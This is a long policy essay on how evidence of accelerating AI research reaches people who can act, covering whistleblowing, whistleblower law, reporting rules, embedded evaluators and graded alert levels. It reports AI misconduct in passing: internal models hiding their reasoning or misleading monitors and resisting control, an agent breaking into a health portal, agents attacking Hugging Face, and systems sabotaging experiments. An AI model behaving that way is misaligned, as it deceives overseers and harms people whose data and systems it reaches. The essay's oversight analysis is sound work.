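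Publishing internal evidence is the hardest step to take back, so it requires strong evidence of danger and good reason to think that quieter routes have failed or would take too long. A researcher who publishes could lose her career and be sued. Readers could also misunderstand the evidence, since even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

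The most serious harm to others may be that the news leads rival companies to speed up. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August, says he believes the company pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement by pushing the frontier. Proof that one developer had tripled its pace could have the same effect, even if it did not reveal the method, because rivals would learn that automating research works.

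In the earlier worked example, going public had a harm of 6 if there was no takeoff and a benefit of 6 if there was, so the threshold was 50%. If going public also speeds up rivals, and this does another 2 of harm in either case, the harm rises to 8, the benefit falls to 4 and the threshold becomes 67%. Leaving out the methods would reduce this added harm, as would waiting until someone else has published a similar figure, which METR has now done for Anthropic.

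Physicists faced this problem in 1939. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which made an enormously powerful explosion possible. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

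### When several people hold the same evidence

Rotblat assumed, correctly, that other scientists could have released the same information. When several people can each release information alone, one person's mistake is enough to make it public. Suppose ten employees hold the same evidence, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

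Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In their model, everyone is unselfish and estimates how much good the action would do. Each person is as likely to guess too high as too low and acts if the estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

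The effect is large even in small groups. If an action's true value is −1 and people's errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%.

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If all ten employees would make the same mistake, the chance of a wrong publication is only 10%. Colleagues at one company probably fall between these two cases. Zarkesh writes that he did not appreciate how motivated his own reasoning was until he left Anthropic, because so many people around him shared his biases. Shared biases make a lone mistake less likely, but they also make the majority's opinion less reliable.

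Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- *Share the evidence and the reasoning before deciding.* Colleagues can do this more easily than strangers. It may not produce agreement, though, and it can be dangerous if the information itself is what should stay secret.
- *Allow for being the most optimistic person in the group.* Someone who could act should ask whether acting would still be right if everyone else had decided against it. In their example, one of two people should act only if her estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and one of four only if it is above 1.
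- *Leave the decision to the group.* People can follow an existing law or rule, hold a vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain genetic experiments until they had discussed the dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

Asking colleagues could change whether the employee should go public. Suppose she thinks a takeoff is 80% likely, and three colleagues who have each weighed the evidence on their own tell her they don't believe it. If each colleague is twice as likely to say this when no takeoff is coming as when one is, her probability should fall to 33%, below the 50% she needs to go public. Silence would be weaker evidence, because colleagues who agree with her may be afraid for their jobs.

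Daniel Ellsberg is a difficult case for these remedies. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. Most others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. They also suggest that people may remember the good unilateral acts and forget the bad ones. But they concede that unilateral acts may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them.

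When several researchers could each publish a warning alone, the one who most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to do it. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, is a good reason to consult colleagues and try confidential channels before publishing, but a much weaker reason never to publish. A vote among a developer's staff would be a flawed way to decide, because many of them own shares in the company and so have a financial interest in the result.

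The opposite failure is that everyone leaves publishing to someone else. If publishing would do good and ten people each act on their own judgement, at least one will probably go ahead. But each may keep quiet because the other nine could speak instead. If that cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2%, there is an 82% chance that nobody does. A joint statement that needs everyone's signature can fail in a related way, because the most reluctant person can block it. Employees who share a concern could avoid both problems by agreeing who will report it, to whom and by what date.

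### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. According to the text published by FindLaw, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" her information shows either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the developer has broken the state's transparency rules for frontier AI. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, covering mass casualties or very costly damage from a single incident.

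Evidence of acceleration alone would probably not meet the first test, since a doubling in the pace of research does not point to any particular incident. The employee would have to connect the acceleration to one, for example with test results showing that the model could escape its developer's control. The second test might be easier to meet, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A measurement could count if it showed that a company had crossed its own threshold without doing what it had promised to do next.

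The employee might not be covered at all. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, note that the new rights to report catastrophic risks belong only to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. An engineer who only uses the newest model might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general law covers employees in every industry, but only when they disclose a suspected violation of the law.

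A researcher covered by SB 53 can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not making clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. If her employer retaliates, a court can quickly order it to stop while the case continues.

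In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the act. To be protected, they must have had "reasonable grounds to believe that the information on breaches reported was true" when they reported it, and that it fell within the directive's scope. Acceleration alone would not be a breach, because the act does not forbid fast research. A company could breach the act by failing to assess serious risks from a model on the European market, and evidence of acceleration might help to show that it had. But the act largely excludes models that companies use only for research.

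The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill from Republican Chuck Grassley and five other senators, comes closest to covering acceleration. It would protect someone who reports conduct that she "reasonably believes constitutes" an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. A violation would include any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. If a company found that its pace had tripled and changed nothing, an employee could argue that it was failing to respond. The company would reply that a faster pace is not a specific danger. Her case would therefore be doubtful if she reported only acceleration, but strong if safeguards were also failing.

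The bill also offers more to people who suffer retaliation, who could get their jobs back with double the pay they had lost. No contract could take these rights away, which matters because AI companies have allegedly used restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage staff from going to the government, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Grassley's office. The bill would also cover former employees and contractors, and it explicitly lists Congress as a place to report. But Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed in June 2026 that the bill had not moved since it went to committee in May 2025, and it will expire with this Congress in January if it does not pass.

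All three tests depend on whether the employee's belief was reasonable, so she would not lose protection just because the alarm turned out to be false. She also doesn't have to think a takeoff is more likely than not. Good evidence of a 10% chance could make it reasonable to believe there is a danger, although the danger would still have to be specific enough.

Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill protects someone who goes to a newspaper or posts the evidence online. The EU directive does in some cases, such as when they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or when they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. In the earlier example, legal protection lowered the threshold for going public from 50% to 25%. An American employee would have to report confidentially to get most of that benefit.

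### Letters, resignations and leaks

| Case | Evidence offered | Channel | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | The experience of 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Open letter, with some signers anonymous | California later passed whistleblower protections |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, July 2026 | A contract with the Pentagon | Petition and internal proposal, then a public resignation | Google restated its policy, which Turner said was not binding |
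| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Three years at two developers, and what colleagues said in private | Public resignation | A senior colleague agreed in public |
| Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026 | Accounts of how unreleased models behaved in tests | More than two dozen sources speaking to a news outlet | Calls in Congress to hear from them |
| Shaya Zarkesh, formerly of Anthropic, November 2026 | Almost two years inside, and conversations after leaving | Open letter to former colleagues | Too recent to judge at the start of December |

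The 2024 letter was about the freedom to warn people, not any particular danger. Its signers wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to set up anonymous ways to reach boards and regulators, and to tolerate public disclosure when other channels had failed. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* describes SB 53 as a response to insiders, including former OpenAI and DeepMind staff, who had complained about restrictive exit agreements. The letter therefore seems to have contributed to a change in the law, but that took more than a year, and a warning about a takeoff might have to work within weeks.

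Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. Two months later Amodei gave an essay almost the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This suggests that the idea had reached Anthropic's leadership, but OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the letter, and the attack may have done more to change minds.

Turner took the steps roughly in order of how hard they are to reverse. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he got more than 250 employees to back a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon deal. He resigned only after Google signed. His complaint that the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance was specific enough for others to check. It did not stop the deal, so specific evidence and patience do not guarantee success.

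Coxon attracted far more attention with much less specific evidence. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post drew more than 125 million views. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but was worried about what the pressure to win would do later. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction.

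His resignation was therefore a forecast by a well-placed person, not a disclosure of wrongdoing. It is also weak evidence about whether a takeoff had begun, because researchers had been resigning in alarm since at least 2024 and another resignation was likely whether or not research was accelerating. Coxon gave up shares to speak out, which makes it easier to believe that he was sincere. He left Anthropic after four months, and none of his shares would have vested until six.

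Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more informative public reply. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that current models were not an extinction threat. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, saw this kind of endorsement by current staff as what set the resignation apart from earlier ones. In February, Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic warning that the "world is in peril", but Global News called his message cryptic in *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Hubinger's example also suggests an option between signing a letter and resigning, which is to speak publicly under one's own name and stay in the job, though not every employer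 would allow it.

The largest disclosure was Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they said that internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that in some tests the models had been difficult or impossible to control. With so many sources, one person's mistake is unlikely to explain the story. However, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

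Politicians responded quickly. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees. Senator Brian Schatz, a sponsor of the whistleblower bill, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run, though it may have planned the delay before the story appeared.

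These employees took a legal risk they could have avoided by reporting the same facts to the Attorney General, at least if SB 53 covered them. But they reached the public immediately, which no confidential report could have done. They described how the models behaved without revealing how to build them, so they gave rivals little help.

Nobody in these cases published a measurement of how fast AI research was accelerating. The best public number came from METR's study of Anthropic. The study produced better evidence than any resignation and put nobody's job at risk, but it was possible only because Anthropic agreed to it. An employee at a developer that doesn't allow outside evaluators would have a stronger case for going to a regulator, and a lower threshold for going public if the regulator did nothing.

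## Getting evidence to the people with authority to act

A developer could know for months that its research was speeding up before any official heard about it. The table shows who holds each kind of evidence about a takeoff, who could act on it, and how long the evidence takes to reach them.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who could act | Channel | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research is speeding up | The developer, and any evaluators it has let in | The developer's managers; no federal official has a power written for this | Voluntary publication | 11 weeks for METR's study of Anthropic |
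| Staff are using an unreleased model | The developer | The developer; state officials, mainly by enforcing reporting duties | Confidential summaries | Up to three months |
| An AI system has caused an incident | The developer, and sometimes the victim | The developer, the victim, state officials | Incident reports | By law, 24 hours to 15 days; in one case, 84 days |
| Classified or unpublished government tests | Government testers | Federal agencies, for example through export controls | Inside the government | No fixed time; three days after a model's release in June 2026 |

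Government test results can be the fastest to reach officials with the authority to act, because the testers work for the same government. But the results may not reach the company at all. In June, Anthropic had to respond to an order that gave no specific reasons.

### Why evidence of acceleration stays inside companies

Developers use their best models internally before selling them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. While only staff can use a model, customers, academics and rivals can't examine it for themselves, so they rely on what the company chooses to tell them.

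The company also profits from continuing. A model that speeds up research widens its owner's lead every week, and an official who heard about it might order a halt. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies could understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention. A company that is recruiting or raising money is tempted to overstate it, so officials can't assume that the figures they receive are too low.

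When evidence is slow to reach an official, the official needs more of it to justify acting. The emergency order in the earlier worked example had a harm of 30, a benefit of 60 and a threshold of 33%. If the order loses 15 units of benefit for each month the evidence takes to arrive, after three months its benefit falls to 15 and the threshold rises to 67%.

### What the reporting laws cover

| Rule | What developers report about internal use | When | To whom |
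|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | Every quarter; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus a registration statement | Every quarter; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in the same emergencies; registration every two years | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
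| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A high-level safety framework; serious incidents | Incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, July version, not passed | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | Periodically; incidents within 72 hours | The Commerce Department |

All four cover internal models to some extent, but they treat automated research only as a possible source of danger. None requires a company to report how fast its research is progressing. The November changes to the FRONTIER Act would reportedly add disclosure about recursive self-improvement.

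A fifth measure, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer. Introduced in Congress in June 2026, it would require reports about models that a company uses only internally. The bill describes a reportable model as one that "when unprompted" has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, as quoted by Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. This is the only wording in the group aimed directly at a takeoff, but "when unprompted" could exclude most of the evidence, since researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. A company might never have to report a model that tripled the pace of research because engineers kept giving it tasks.

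Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found three weaknesses in rules of this kind.

The first is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". If a company gives a model to ten engineers in January, a hundred in February and everyone in March, it is unclear when extensive use began. In Europe, the AI Act's exclusion of research models may be narrower than it looks. Kwon and Casper argue that a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system for its own use, and that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify for the act's exemption for scientific research. If they are right, the act covers most of the internal models that matter here, though these boundaries are still untested.

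Reports can also arrive too late. A company can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and link it with other models, without releasing a new version. The company decides when these changes add up to something it must disclose. If it decides they don't, the next report comes at the end of the quarter. If a new generation of models arrived every 40 days, as in the earlier example of a tripled pace, two could arrive between quarterly reports.

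Finally, officials can't check what they are told. The state laws require summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither law provides for independent verification. European officials get detailed reports only on models that count as being on the market. Some proposed laws would let officials demand code and model weights, but officials have to know that a model exists before they can ask for it. New York's register will list developers but not the models they use internally. For a takeoff, a list of those models would matter more, because the leading developers are already known.

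Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does inside the company, such as work the company relies on, or on a numerical threshold, such as the total computing power used to run it. Officials could verify the threshold more easily, but it might not track the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the developer instead of the model, with duties that start once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. This suits a takeoff better because officials and developers wouldn't have to argue about which model caused the acceleration or when staff began to use it extensively. Maheshwari and colleagues would deal with the timing by having developers write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

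### An 84-day delay

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health portal and reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

OpenAI took 54 days to find out what its agent had done and another 30 to tell the government. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started when the company found out would have cut 27 days from the second period but would not have shortened the first. Better monitoring inside the company could therefore have saved twice as much time as the strictest reporting law.

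The American state laws might not have helped. An agent that reads private files without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer may not have caused a "critical safety incident". If it had, OpenAI would have reported it to California, whose officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Kwon and Casper list no foreign governments among the recipients.

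Evidence of acceleration would probably take longer to arrive than news of a break-in. In July, Hugging Face itself noticed that it had been attacked. Acceleration, unlike a break-in, has no date or victim, so nobody outside the company is likely to notice it first, and a reporting deadline that runs from the day of discovery might never start.

### Which measurements to report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. It recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry, and names four promising candidates:

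- *AI's part in major decisions.* When managers approve a training run or divide up computing power, they record whether AI drafted the options or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged.
- *Subversion incidents.* The company counts the times an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment, hide its misbehaviour or manipulate a test during real work, and grades how serious each one was.
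- *The use of computing power.* If a growing share goes to running AI agents inside the company, compared with serving customers, the company is probably automating more of its research.
- *The capital share.* This is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If its computing bill triples, the share rises to 90%.

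A large training run would also raise the capital share, so officials should read that figure alongside data on how much computing power goes to training and how much to running agents.

None of the four measures how fast AI is improving, so an official who received only these figures could see a company automate its research without knowing whether its models were improving faster. A more direct measure in the paper is how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same test score. The paper rates this as low to moderately sensitive, and less sensitive as an industry total, so there is a good case for adding it to the government's list. In their September paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues propose that companies report the pace of progress. They also want to know how each company divides its research budget among people, experiments and AI researchers, which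 would improve the very uncertain estimates of r, the returns to research effort.

These measures mostly describe automation that has already happened, and they could stay almost flat just before a takeoff. Suppose AI does 95% of the research, but progress is no faster because people still have to choose the direction of the research. If AI then learns to do the last 5%, research could accelerate dramatically while the measured share of automation barely moves. Officials should therefore give much less weight to a steady figure than to a rising one.

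### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can investigate a company directly instead of waiting for it to report. An early example was METR's pilot report, published on 19 May 2026, on the risk that AI agents could run out of control inside AI companies. It covered February and March. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic collaborated closely on it. It also prompted companies to make statements about automation that no law required. OpenAI reported using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google in almost all work involving coding, technical design or generating research ideas. Even with four companies cooperating, the findings came out about seven weeks after the period they covered.

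Embedded evaluators should be faster because they are already inside the company when something changes. By December 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to admit some, though on different terms.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with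 the six as they would with colleagues.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

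On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can see material such as source code, training data and unfinished models, but only what each evaluation needs. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

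In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms do not meet Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The difference is important for detecting a takeoff because an evaluator with a defined question and a list of files may answer the question well but never see that experiments in another department now take half as long.

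Money is another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for evaluations by its AI business, Faculty, while the nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. They have a point, because an evaluator that might lose a much larger contract has a reason to describe a doubling as inconclusive. Nonprofits avoid this conflict but may not be able to afford enough staff.

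Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." A more basic difference is that bank examiners work for an agency that can give the bank orders, while METR is a private organisation that can publish its findings but depends on people with authority to read them.

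Congress could close that gap by requiring embedded evaluators by law, as Amodei proposed in November, and naming an official whom they must alert. Chan and colleagues suggest that either accredited private auditors or government bodies could do the work, and cite nuclear inspectors and bank examiners as models. A legal duty would also stop a company from removing its evaluators when their findings became inconvenient.

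### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a national rule on outside auditors. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to having independent external auditors, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

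The accord is voluntary, so a company that appointed a friendly auditor or ignored a hostile one would break no law. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, which suggests that a company can comply by choosing its own evaluators and negotiating the terms of their access. The accord has probably still made outside auditing more common, since it commits companies such as Meta and xAI to something that only Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised in the weeks before.

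In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. Congress has given the Force no powers of its own, so it cannot make a developer hand over measurements or stop a training run. Clayton can advise the president and ask other agencies to use their own powers, such as the Commerce Department's export controls. His position should give him access to classified test results, but he has no similar access to what happens inside a company.

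The Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, may have more legal power to get answers. It has opened an investigation of the whole industry and can compel companies to produce documents. But it enforces rules against unfair and deceptive business practices, and a company that speeds up its research without misleading anyone has not obviously broken them.

### Whether more reporting would help

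Developers' first objection is that the evidence contains trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking such secrets. The objection is reasonable for some evidence but weak for the rest. If a developer disclosed that its models were improving twice as fast as last year, a rival would learn very little about how to do the same. The rival would learn a great deal from the methods behind the improvement, but evaluators also need to know those methods to judge whether the improvement will last. This is why METR's study of Anthropic is heavily redacted.

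Confidential reports would solve much of this problem. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle commercial secrets, although doing the same for AI would take secure facilities and expert staff. Industry totals would protect companies less than they might expect, because if three companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two.

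Fist and colleagues prefer publication. They argue that the leading companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts already, and that the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They note that in 2020 OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-3. Yet they would keep this disclosure voluntary and use the law only for matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. A company is least likely to volunteer its figures when they are most alarming, so companies could stop disclosing under a voluntary system at the start of a takeoff. A legal duty to report confidentially, with publication left to the company, would avoid this.

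Leaks are a bigger worry when one government office holds every developer's figures, because a spy would need to break into only one place. Officials could reduce the risk by routinely collecting figures on the pace of progress and the extent of automation, but reading about the methods only on each developer's premises, as embedded evaluators can.

Some reports may also be impossible to interpret. METR reported in a 20 November update that models' abilities in AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. If specialists with inside access are unsure, a state emergency office with a quarterly summary will not do better. This is a good reason to pay for expertise, as Chan and colleagues recommend, to standardise the definitions, and to start collecting figures early. One figure from one company means little, but eight quarters of figures from five companies would show how much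 the figures normally fluctuate, and officials can't collect those two years of data after a takeoff has begun.

The most serious objection is that officials may receive good evidence and do nothing. California's emergency office can forward a report to the federal government but does not have to. Federal officials may lack the power to halt the research, and those who have it might not want to use it against a firm that is winning a race with China or supporting the stock market.

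Reports would be useful even to an official who lacked the power to act, because legislators are more likely to create that power when they can see a trend. They would matter even more once the official had it. If a company challenged a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to justify the order, whereas METR needed 11 weeks to study one willing company. The Secretary could meet that deadline with two years of reports on file, but probably not by starting to collect evidence on the day of the order.

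A lack of will is harder to fix, but legislators could require the official who receives a report of sharp acceleration to state in writing, within a week, what the government will do and why. The official would also have to send a copy to the relevant committees of Congress. The official could still do nothing, but other people with authority would know about the report and could question the decision.

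## Setting graded alert levels, with lessons from nuclear, pandemic and weather warnings

Officials who receive a report of accelerating AI research will act faster if they have already agreed what to do. A graded alert system records that agreement. Suppose a riverside town has a water gauge on its bridge. At three metres the flood warden checks it every hour, at four the council hands out sandbags, and at five the police evacuate the lowest streets. People can return once the water has stayed below four metres for a day.

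Before any rain fell, the town decided which observation counts, who declares each alert level, what everyone does at that level and when the level comes down. It also applied the threshold rule in advance. Because sandbags are cheap, the council hands them out at a water height that usually doesn't lead to a flood. For AI, the sign that defines each alert level should make a takeoff probable enough to justify every action assigned to that level.

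### Nuclear power plants

American nuclear plants use four emergency classes. The table combines the definitions in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Classification* with examples of electrical failure from the nuclear industry's standard guidance.

| Class | Condition | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety could decline | The plant loses all outside power for 15 minutes | Staff get ready and follow set procedures |
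| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Only one power source is left for emergency equipment for 15 minutes | Emergency staff stand by; outside authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | The plant loses all mains and generator power for 15 minutes | Monitoring teams go out; evacuation staff take up their posts |
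| General Emergency | Serious core damage has happened or soon will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Power will probably not return before the core is in danger | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

The conditions in the third column are emergency action levels. Operators can check them with a control panel and a clock, without estimating the probability of a meltdown. Because no list can cover everything, the person in charge can also declare an emergency on their own judgement.

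That person has 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the instruments show that the plant has reached an action level, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The first deadline starts when the evidence is available, so waiting to feel certain does not extend it. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators took almost three hours to declare an emergency.

Louisiana's emergency agency, GOHSEP, tells residents in *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels* that they don't need to do anything during an Unusual Event or an Alert, the lower emergency classes at a nuclear plant. Facilities that only process nuclear materials have just two classes, because they need fewer kinds of response. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were divided and unsure about how many tiers of AI thresholds there should be. The nuclear example suggests that a scale needs a new level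 only where somebody would do something different.

Experts use the better-known International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, to tell the public how serious an event was, and they often revise their rating as they learn more. Japan ordered the first evacuations around Fukushima on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake, but did not rate the accident at 7 until 12 April. A scale like INES would help people compare past AI incidents, but would be too slow for deciding whether to stop a training run.

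### Missile warning

In 1980 American officers had about 30 minutes between the launch of a Soviet land-based missile and its impact, and possibly less for one launched from a submarine. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described three conferences that the officers could call:

- In a *missile display conference*, duty officers at four command posts compared their data.
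- In a *threat assessment conference*, senior officers joined them and took first steps to protect American forces.
- In a *missile attack conference*, the president would have joined.

From January 1979 to June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

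Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two began with faults in the American system. On 9 November 1979, somebody accidentally fed simulated data into the computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assessed the warnings. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip put random 2s in the missile counts sent to other command posts, which should have read zero.

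At 2:26 that June morning, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and displays at different posts showed different attacks. The crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard until the conference ended. It made sense to start the engines on weak evidence, because doing so took little effort, was easy to reverse and would have been useless if done late.

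Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 incidents had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. The false alarm the previous November came closer to disaster. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, screens showed 1,400 missiles, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how President Carter's national security adviser was about to call him when the warning turned out to be false. After three more incidents in May and June 1980, the defence secretary told Carter that the situation was "very serious". The graded system prevented an irreversible response, but with less time to spare than the senators' account of June suggests.

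The system relied on two kinds of sensor that were unlikely to make the same mistake. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radar tracked the missile itself. In June the false numbers all came through NORAD's own messages, so several alarming screens amounted to one piece of evidence. Strategic Air Command had been alerting its crews on any indication of attack, but afterwards it told duty officers to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions. GAO, the congressional auditor, judged that this and other changes should prevent the same errors.

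Hart and Goldwater also advised keeping the assessment of an attack separate from the response to it. In AI, an evaluator could declare the alert level while managers and officials decided how to carry out the agreed actions. Managers who would lose money from a pause would then have less influence over whether the evidence justified one.

### Pandemics

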